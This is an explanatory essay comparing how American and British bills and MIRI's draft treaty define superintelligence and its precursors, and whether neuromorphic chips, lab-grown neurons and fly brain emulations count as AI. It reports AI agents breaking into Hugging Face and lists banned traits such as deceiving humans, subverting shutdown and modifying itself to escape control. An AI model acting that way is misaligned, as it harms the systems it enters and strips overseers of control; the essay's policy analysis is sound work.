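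*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two ways for an AI system to qualify as superintelligent. The first is to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or to be easy to modify so that it does. The second is to be able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

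The bill's test of cognitive performance covers more than its name suggests. People generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under the summary's wording, a system that only equals human reasoning across a broad range of tasks would be banned, so AGI would be illegal too. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Brockman has reasons to promote a new product, and there is no agreed test for AGI, but a prosecutor could still cite his statement.

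### One trait is enough

The bill also forbids systems that fall well short of superintelligence. As Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason, it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and using it only inside a company counts as deployment.

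The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and includes getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors' first announcement of the bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a banned ability.

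Several of these traits have little to do with general intelligence. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs. A model trained only on the genomes of viruses might help someone design a biological weapon, although it couldn't hold a conversation. Its developers could argue that such a model could never "lead to" superintelligence. A court would then have to decide whether having a listed trait is enough for the ban to apply, or whether the prosecution must also show that the model could lead to superintelligence.

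Some safety researchers train small models to deceive so that they can study deception, the kind of work the EU's research exemption most clearly protects. Because the wording Schlangen quotes includes the word "possess", a university that kept such a model on its own computers would be breaking the law.

### Would the bill ban AI already in use?

Schlangen argues that it would, mainly because the sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. He also cites METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. He allows that people could debate whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that "automate"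 has no such qualifier.

A press release doesn't bind a court, and a defence lawyer could argue that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it. A model that writes the code while people choose the experiments would then fall outside that half of the phrase. The hacking trait is harder to dispute. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so at least one company has had systems with that ability. Schlangen's reading therefore seems right for the leading models, and perhaps for many weaker ones.

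The sponsors might not see this as a mistake. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to systems that already existed. It cited the July break-in, which it said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover, and similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta. It also noted that all three companies had promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

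Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Sanders and Casar also distinguish between removing dangerous capabilities and destroying superintelligence. The new department would supervise both, so a company might keep a model if it removed the forbidden ability. That answers part of Schlangen's objection. But removing an ability can be difficult, because the same ability that helps a bank's engineers find security flaws can help a thief find them.

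Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Developers often can't tell what a large model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it, and by then they already possess it. American courts apply the rule against vague statutes most strictly to criminal laws, so phrases such as "could lead to" would probably be challenged early.

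Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, rejected the idea of a ban altogether, so better drafting wouldn't resolve its objections. It called many of the worst risks speculative and warned that China would carry on regardless.

The bill will lapse in January unless the current Congress passes it. For the next Congress, Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which, according to Schlangen, mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. If the skinny bill instead borrowed the existing bill's trait about AI research, it would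 be much shorter than that bill but would keep the part of the list that leading companies are most likely to breach in their daily work.

### A similar definition in a bill that bans nothing

Some of the summary's phrases had appeared a year earlier in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Their bill also covers AI that "can easily be modified" to reach the standard, and it also speaks of matching or exceeding human cognitive performance. But it sets the standard higher. To count as superintelligence, AI must have all of these characteristics:

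- it can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed humans in most domains or tasks, including learning and decision-making;
- it can potentially modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

"Most domains" is more demanding than "a broad range". A highly capable system that only answers questions would fail the autonomy condition. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" make the condition on self-modification easier to meet.

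Developers would have little reason to dispute the definition, because none of their duties depends on it. The Department of Energy would use it only to know what to look out for. The department would run a testing programme and draw up options for Congress, up to and including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

A developer must join the programme if it trains a system with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, or takes steps to start such a training run. It must hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refuses may not deploy the system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy can propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>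 operations to train, so the programme would not have covered them.

The bill's other definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its programming, which, read literally, covers an ordinary software bug. This breadth does little harm because the department would only collect data on such incidents, but it would be alarming in a criminal law.

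### The British bill: power over the state

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 that defines superintelligence by its threat to national security rather than by comparison with human intelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. In the draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a superintelligent system is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities, namely the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. The version before Parliament uses almost the same words, judging by the quotation in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

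This definition avoids having to say what intelligence is, a requirement that Schuett considered a weakness of many definitions. A program that could only shut down police and military networks might count as superintelligence, while a system that outdid every living mathematician would not if it posed no threat to the authorities. Sobel and ControlAI had earlier proposed a narrower definition in an amendment to another bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system had to be able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight "and upend international stability".

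Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so this bill also defines precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants. Computing is the main resource, and ministers could require large suppliers to keep a register of their customers. The skills are attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely, and the bill lists automated AI research as one.

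The American bill forbids having a system with a listed trait. The British draft mostly restricts what developers do, making it a crime to carry out work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could therefore keep using its existing models, but training a better one would be legally risky, because a model that improves at programming will often improve at hacking. If that happened by accident, the law would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had failed to consider the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

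The skills count only if the system can exercise them "independently", without meaningful human direction. This condition probably excludes the virus model if a biologist has to choose each design and take it to the lab. Neither the sponsors nor Roll Call mention such a condition when describing the American bill's trait about weapons.

Under the British draft, a scientific purpose would be no defence to a charge of intentionally developing superintelligence. The accused could not plead that the work was meant to be beneficial, or that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts systems built solely for science.

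The accelerant clause has a gap, however. It covers research by AI systems that act with "material autonomy", which excludes any system whose objectives, designs and methods a person specified or approved before each material stage. Under ControlAI's clause on skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't help the developer, but the accelerant clause has no such safeguard. A laboratory could let AI agents plan and run nearly all its experiments, have an employee click "approve" at each stage, and argue that the research wasn't autonomous.

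The bill has little chance of becoming law in its present form, as private members' bills rarely do. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government wouldn't support this one, though it was considering narrower measures on national security. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than seventy members of both houses had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill.

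### A treaty that counts chips and restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". This standard is more demanding than any in the bills, but inspectors would seldom need to apply it because they would count computing operations and chips instead.

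The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in S. 2938. A company could still train a model with 10 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. The treaty exempts narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and a list of approved methods.

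Inspectors would also monitor any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A university department with a small cluster could therefore work unobserved and stay well below the banned amount of computation.

These limits would become outdated like any other computing threshold. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations now would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over two and a half years, and nobody would be monitoring the runs that produced it. MIRI addresses this in Article VIII, which restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. If researchers stop finding more efficient methods, the thresholds stay useful for longer.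 But the article also restricts science much more than a limit on large training runs does, since developing a new training algorithm may take only a whiteboard and a few chips.

MIRI's researchers believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they see no political will to do so. They concede that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. If someone discovered a learning method that needed a thousandth of the computing, matching a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take only 10<sup>22</sup>, or 18 days on the small cluster. Monitoring would begin too late or not at all, leaving only the restriction on research to prevent this.

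### The older definition still comes first

| Proposal | What superintelligence means | What applies earlier | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that matches humans at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Any one of six precursor traits | Prison, or the end of the company |
| S. 2938 | AI that is autonomous, matches humans at most tasks and could modify itself beyond control | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Compulsory testing |
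| UK bill | AI that could defeat the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Improving a precursor skill; automating AI research | Prison, up to life |
| MIRI's draft treaty | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s; some research | Monitoring, with a ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

Each definition of superintelligence covers any technique, so a company couldn't escape by replacing neural networks with something else. This is a major advantage of defining things by capability. But every entry in the second column begins with "AI", so a prosecutor or inspector must first show that something is AI. That brings back the disputes over wording that capability tests were supposed to avoid.

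S. 2938 defines AI using the language of the 2020 federal statute, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". That phrase fits poorly with the systems the bill's sponsors fear most, which pursue objectives no human gave them. The bill itself lists this as a form of losing control. A court would probably resolve this by looking at the objectives the developers set during training. The bill also defines an AI system as a model, program or tool "within the field of artificial intelligence". That definition depends on how people classify a piece of work, which encourages relabelling.

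The British definition is wider. It covers any system that can adapt its behaviour, in response to inputs or its environment, in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. It doesn't mention machines, software, objectives or inference. It excludes the fixed flood equations because people wrote every step. It should cover the flood network because nobody chose its weights, although a lawyer might argue that a network with frozen weights no longer adapts.

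The definition of AI has more influence when officials decide whose work to inspect than it would years later, if a machine could overpower the police and the army. By then, no judge would acquit the machine's makers because it wasn't technically AI, and the verdict would hardly matter. Both the British accelerant, automated "AI research and development", and Article VIII of MIRI's treaty depend on separating AI research from the rest of science. People who simulate a particular brain might say their work is neither AI nor anything close to it. A team that discovered a far more efficient learning method by studying neurons could truthfully call its work neuroscience, even though this is the kind of discovery that would most undermine the treaty.

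## Do brain-inspired chips and living neural tissue count as AI?

Engineers already build neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of neurons in silicon, and biological computers, which contain real neurons grown from stem cells on electrodes. Both differ greatly from the graphics processors that run most AI, and legislators didn't have either in mind when they chose their definitions and thresholds.

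### How a spiking network works

In an ordinary neural network, every unit passes on a number at every step. In a spiking neural network, a unit is silent most of the time and occasionally sends a brief signal called a spike. A common design gives each unit a running total *v*, which changes at each time step:

*v*(*t* + 1) = λ*v*(*t*) + Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*).

Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if input *i* has just spiked and 0 otherwise, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of that input, and λ is a number below 1 that makes the total, *v*, leak away. When *v* reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and *v* returns to zero.

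Suppose a river gauge sends a spike to a unit each time the water rises by a centimetre. The unit has λ = 0.9, a weight of 0.4 and a threshold of 1. Spikes on three consecutive steps take its total to 0.4, 0.76 and then 1.08, so it fires. Spikes ten steps apart never take the total above about 0.61. The unit therefore detects a fast rise and does almost nothing while the river is steady.

Neuromorphic chips save energy by computing only when a spike arrives and by storing each unit's state next to its weights, so less data has to move. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Intel's Loihi 2 chip holds up to a million artificial neurons and 120 million connections. China's Darwin Monkey, a rack of 960 chips, has more than two billion neurons and 100 billion connections, and draws about 2,000 watts.

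*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to train such a network. Most engineers train it on ordinary hardware and copy the weights to the chip. Standard training relies on calculating how a small change in a weight affects the output. Because a unit either fires or doesn't, engineers substitute a smooth curve for the sudden jump during training. Some chips, including Intel's Loihi, can also learn by themselves using local rules. One rule strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed.

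### How living neurons compute

*Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for a biological computer. Software turns a situation, such as the position of a ball in a video game, into electrical pulses, and electrodes deliver these to the neurons. The electrodes then record how the neurons fire, and the software translates that into an action and sends new pulses that depend on the result. A system of tiny channels feeds the cells and removes their waste.

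The researchers behind the Australian company Cortical Labs used this method to teach about 800,000 neurons to play the video game Pong. The cells received a regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and random noise when it missed, and they gradually hit it more often. The company now sells a $35,000 biological computer, the CL1, that can run Doom, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026).

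In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners switched on a rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore, each drawing about 25 watts. They presented it as a way to reduce the power that AI needs, but Stan (2026) points out in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that their announcement contained no energy figures. Whether the rack saves power depends on how much work it does as well as on its wattage.

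So far these systems do simple things. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports that brain organoids, millimetre-wide clumps of lab-grown brain tissue, recognised Braille characters with up to 83 per cent accuracy when researchers combined several of them. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Cortical Labs has linked 15 CL1s, which did better together at tasks such as recognising symbols.

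### Both can meet the EU definition

The EU AI Act regulates systems, so a chip alone is only a component, whatever its design. If the flood laboratory trains a spiking network on past floods, that network is an AI system, like the laboratory's ordinary neural network, because a computer derived the weights of both from data. The single unit above is probably outside the definition because a person chose its weight, leak and threshold.

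Living neurons are harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines count biological systems as machines if they provide computational capacity. A dish of neurons used to test an epilepsy drug provides none, but the same dish might count as a machine if someone connected it to a game.

To count as AI, the dish of neurons must also infer how to generate its outputs. The Commission describes reinforcement learning as trial and error guided by feedback, which fits the Pong experiment well. A lawyer could object that the Act's recital mentions only machine learning and logic-based approaches, and that cells growing new connections are neither. But the software that translates the neurons' firing into actions may have been trained on data, in which case the system includes ordinary machine learning. To stay outside the definition, a developer would have to write that software by hand and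 also argue that the neurons don't learn, even though their ability to learn is the main reason to buy them.

The Act would impose few duties in either case, because most of this work is exempt as research and playing Doom isn't a high-risk use. The answer could differ under other definitions. South Korea defines AI as an "electronic" implementation of human intellectual abilities, which covers a neuromorphic chip more clearly than living cells. The British bill on superintelligence covers any system that adapts in ways its developers didn't fully specify, and neurons in a dish easily fit that description.

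### Three claimed gaps

The case that AI rules fail for this hardware comes from Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*. They claim that regulators depend on three assumptions that neuromorphic systems break:

- more computing means more capability and risk, although spiking chips do little floating-point arithmetic;
- auditors can inspect fixed weights, although some chips change their weights while in use;
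- developers can document their training data, although a chip may learn continuously from its surroundings.

The claim about computing is partly right. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that the Loihi 2 chip uses fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers. Training a model on it would therefore add nothing to the EU's count of floating-point operations, though it would probably add to California's count. Neither rule's count can include activity in living cells.

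Regulators could try to convert neural activity into operations. Schottlender and colleagues cite an estimate that the human brain performs about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. If that total is divided equally among the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, the 800,000 neurons in the Pong experiment perform about 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. At that rate, they would need more than 30,000 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Such conversions are guesswork, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of many thousands for one dish to reach the threshold in a practical amount of time.

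Neuromorphic chips are not close to the thresholds either, because developers have trained only small models on them. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) cites earlier work in which neuromorphic hardware learned odours and hand gestures. In 2024, Renner and colleagues ran backpropagation, the standard training method, on a spiking chip, according to Kashif and colleagues. Images of handwritten digits are a common test in this field. Training a network with 200,000 weights on 60,000 such images, a hundred times each, takes about 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is less than a trillionth of the EU's threshold.

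Engineers have also run language models on several linked Loihi 2 chips. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that this used as little as a tenth of the energy that small GPUs used. But running a trained model doesn't count towards a training threshold.

The claim about weights is stronger for some kinds of hardware than for others. Engineers can usually read the weights out of a digital chip and save a copy, but nobody can copy a dish of neurons or restore an earlier version of it. The EU Act lets the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning describe in advance how it may change, and changes within that description don't require a new assessment. This works for a hearing aid that adjusts to its wearer within set limits, but less well for living cells, because their provider can't predict how they will change.

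The problem with training data has little to do with hardware. Ordinary software that learns from its users also takes in data that nobody documented beforehand, while a neuromorphic chip running a fixed network doesn't.

### The NorthPole comparison

Kashif and colleagues cite figures for NorthPole, a brain-inspired chip from IBM. Running a language model with 3 billion weights, NorthPole produced 42.19 tokens per second per watt, compared with 0.58 for Nvidia's H100, making it about 72.7 times as efficient. Kashif and colleagues say that rules based on FLOP don't capture these gains.

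The measurements come from IBM's own paper, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*. It also contains results that are less favourable to NorthPole:

| Chip | Requests handled together | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 28 | 0.99 | 42.19 | – |
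| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 72.7 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 8.8 times |
| L4, a low-power Nvidia chip | 64 | 46.34 | 19.18 | 2.2 times |

A GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each step, but it can use them for many requests at once, so running a single request wastes most of that work. The figure of 72.7 therefore compares a busy NorthPole system with an H100 set up to answer one user as fast as possible. The comparison is fair for someone who needs very quick answers, since NorthPole was faster than every GPU in the table, but it isn't a general measure of efficiency.

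Appuswamy and colleagues also used the same power figure for a GPU regardless of how many requests it handled, and they acknowledge that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. Both kinds of chip stored weights in 4 bits, but NorthPole also used 4 bits for most of the signals between layers, while the GPUs used 16. (Kashif and colleagues mistakenly say the GPUs' weights had 16 bits.) IBM's researchers attribute NorthPole's performance mainly to its fast on-chip memory and secondarily to its lower precision.

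None of this affects whether the model meets a training threshold. IBM trained it from scratch in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, whether IBM later runs the model on NorthPole or on an H100. NorthPole couldn't have trained it. IBM originally wrote that the chip "does not support training", as quoted in Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware*. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM fine-tuned a later model, with 8 billion weights, on eight H100s over two weeks.

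Using less energy also doesn't mean doing fewer operations. For each token, either chip multiplies about 3 billion weights and adds up the results, which takes roughly 6 billion operations. Kashif and colleagues suggest that NorthPole needs about a hundred times fewer, based on "synaptic events", but NorthPole isn't a spiking chip in the sense described above. It multiplies whole matrices in a fixed sequence, regardless of the data. The main idea it takes from the brain is keeping memory close to computation.

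The chip is also a poor example of the other two gaps, because its weights stay fixed while it runs. Yet Kashif and colleagues cite the NorthPole paper for the statement that neuromorphic systems learn continuously. These measurements don't support their warning, though it may still be right for chips that do learn.

They propose two new measures. One is the energy a chip uses per output, which would help buyers but could mislead regulators, since a dangerous model doesn't become safer on a more efficient chip. The other is the share of a chip's connections that change in a given period. If 1.2 million of Loihi 2's 120 million connections changed in an hour, the share would be 1 per cent. An auditor who saw a sudden increase would know that the system had started learning something, although a few important changes could barely affect the share.

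### NorthPole under the American chip limit

Kashif and colleagues also warn that export controls based on computing power may miss neuromorphic chips entirely. But 3A090, the US export control entry for AI chips, includes "neural processors", and its formula counts integer operations, so whether it covers NorthPole depends on the chip's speed and size.

NorthPole has 256 cores, each of which performs 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, according to Akopyan's IBM slides, *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (2024). At Neural Loop's figure of 400 million cycles per second, the chip performs about 210 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a total processing performance of about 1,678. Dividing that by the chip's area of 795 mm² (25 by 31.8 mm, according to the slides) gives a performance density of 2.1.

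Paragraph 3A090.b starts at a performance of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. NorthPole meets neither condition, so it falls outside the paragraph. The H100's performance is 15,824, more than nine times NorthPole's.

The result assumes that IBM counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as the industry usually does. If IBM counts the pair as one, the performance doubles to about 3,355 and the density to 4.2, so 3A090.b covers the chip. It would also cover a successor of the same size with a clock about 43 per cent faster. NorthPole's brain-inspired design makes no difference, since an ordinary chip with the same speed and area would get the same result.

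The formula fits true spiking chips less well because it counts multiplications followed by additions, while a unit that receives a simple spike only adds a weight to its total. An exporter could argue that such a chip has a performance of zero under it.

### The entry for "neural computers"

An older export-control entry might cover such a chip anyway. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list has included "neural computers" for more than two decades, and the EU and the United States both control them under the number 4A004. *Classification Details*, a third-party summary of the American entry, lists national security among the reasons for control and mentions licence exceptions, including one for low-value shipments.

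The technical note in the European list describes neural computers as devices built or altered to "mimic the behaviour" of one or more neurons. It then narrows this to devices whose hardware can change the weights and numbers of the connections between many computing components, based on previous data.

NorthPole fails that test because it can't change its own weights. Loihi comes closer, since it has circuits that adjust weights according to past spikes, but it is less clear whether Loihi changes the *number* of connections. An exporter could argue that the chip only adjusts existing connections, and an official could reply that reducing a weight to zero removes a connection.

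The entry has no minimum speed, so a tiny chip can qualify as easily as a supercomputer. BrainChip's Akida, for example, can learn on the chip and is meant for wearable devices that run on milliwatts. If 4A004 covers Akida, a company might need a licence to export it for a fitness band, but not to export NorthPole. Drafters in the 1990s may have expected neural computers to be rare and powerful, but the category now arguably includes some of the least powerful AI hardware on sale.

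Living neurons fit the narrower test better than any chip because they strengthen, weaken, grow and lose connections in response to past activity. But it is doubtful that cells are "hardware", or that a neuron can "mimic" a neuron. In Singapore, the partners grew the neurons locally, so the CL1s may have entered the country without neurons. If so, officials would have to decide whether a CL1 without neurons was a specially designed component of a neural computer.

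### Rules for neural tissue

Governments are also writing rules for "neurotechnology", such as implants that read brain signals. UNESCO's recommendation on its ethics, adopted in November 2025, defines the term to include devices, systems and procedures that directly measure, analyse or modulate the nervous system. Stanford Law School's *Are Neural Organoids Part of “Neurotechnology”?* concludes that the term probably doesn't cover brain organoids, though a court or regulator could decide otherwise.

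UNESCO's definition is broad, and the phrase "encompassing both hardware and software" can be read as a limit or as two examples. But its drafters were thinking mostly of medical and consumer devices, and the recommendation never mentions organoids. The OECD's 2019 recommendation uses a similar definition. So does the MIND Act, a US Senate bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission study how neurotechnology companies handle data.

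It is also unclear whether a clump of cells in a dish is a "nervous system." If it is, the CL1 fits the definition, because the electrodes beneath its neurons measure and modulate them. That would change little, because both recommendations are voluntary and the bill isn't law. Stanford Law School suggests that officials say the rules don't cover organoids for now, but leave open applying them later. Its reason is that rules for headsets may suit living tissue badly. The day after UNESCO's vote, a group of experts called in *Science* for global monitoring of organoid research.

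The binding rules for neural tissue mostly concern where the cells came from. American rules on human research subjects apply to much work with samples from identifiable living people, and European data protection law can cover a donor's genetic data. Britain's Human Tissue Act generally requires consent to store or use human tissue for research, but it doesn't treat material created outside the body as human tissue. A British laboratory may therefore need a donor's consent to keep a skin sample, but the Act doesn't require consent for the neurons grown from that sample or for connecting them to a computer.

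## Would a brain emulation count as AI?

A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, built from measurements of its cells and connections, and contains no living tissue. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that produce the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes. A language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

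The diary model is plainly AI under the law because a machine learned it from data. The emulation is harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines don't mention brain emulation, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on it, so any answer is only an argument.

### How researchers copy a brain

Researchers first record how neurons fire in a living animal, often by making active cells glow. They may also switch particular neurons on or off with light to see what changes. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and how many synapses, or signalling junctions, link them.

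Besides the map, a simulation needs values for how much input makes each cell fire, how strongly each synapse acts and how quickly signals fade. Electron microscope images reveal little of this, so modellers borrow the values from other experiments or adjust them until the model behaves correctly. Some then connect the model to a simulated body, whose movements change the model's next sensory input.

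| Animal | Neurons | Mapping so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; people still correcting the map |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, including the nerve cord | Complete maps of both sexes |
| Mouse | Tens of millions | A cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

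The most recent fly brain map came out in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and call it the largest brain map to date. They also say that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Recording activity is harder, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

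### Two models of a fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the brain of a female fly, with about 50 million connections. Each is a leaky spiking unit, like those on neuromorphic chips, with a voltage *v* that rests at −52 millivolts and triggers a spike at −45. Incoming signals add to a quantity *g*, which pushes the voltage up or down and then fades:

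d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*<sub>rest</sub>)) / 20 ms

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

When an upstream neuron fires, *g* changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells. The change is positive if the upstream neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. A single spike through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 millivolts to *g*, but *g* fades so fast that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so one such spike isn't enough, but two arriving together will make it fire.

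The synapse counts in this whole-brain model come from the connectome, and most of the other numbers come from earlier studies of flies. Machine-learning software predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and the modellers used these predictions to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits. The only number they chose themselves was the 0.275. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons were strongly active, a particular motor neuron fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. That motor neuron helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

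Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions by experiment, and 91 per cent were right. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes 95 per cent, which matches a test on 106 types of neuron. But only 14 of those types made flies extend the proboscis, so a model that predicted no extension for every type would have scored 87 per cent. The researchers found better evidence that the wiring matters when they shuffled the strengths of the connections. The sugar neurons then activated the motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas they always did so with the real strengths.

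Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined measured wiring with training in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their vision model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. They fixed the wiring and left 734 numbers to be set by training: two electrical properties for each cell type and the strength of a synapse for each pair of connected types. They then fed the model video clips and used standard deep-learning methods to adjust those numbers until it could estimate how things in the clips were moving.

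"Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system" describes 50 versions of a model built from the fly's neural wiring, all trained without recordings of neural activity. Taken together, the ten best versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming. Versions with random values for the model's 734 trainable parameters also predicted responses to brightness well, but they did poorly on the direction of motion, so predicting those responses required training as well as the wiring.

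### The fly models under the EU definition

| Element | Whole-brain model | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | Met; a person picks the neurons to stimulate and the program works out the rest | Met |
| Adaptiveness | Absent, but optional | Absent after training, but optional |
| Objectives | Arguable; the code contains no goal, but implicit objectives count | Met; the goal is a small error in estimating motion |
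| Inference | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Outputs | Met; predicted firing rates | Met; estimated motion and predicted neural activity |
| Influence | Met if another program can use the results | Same |

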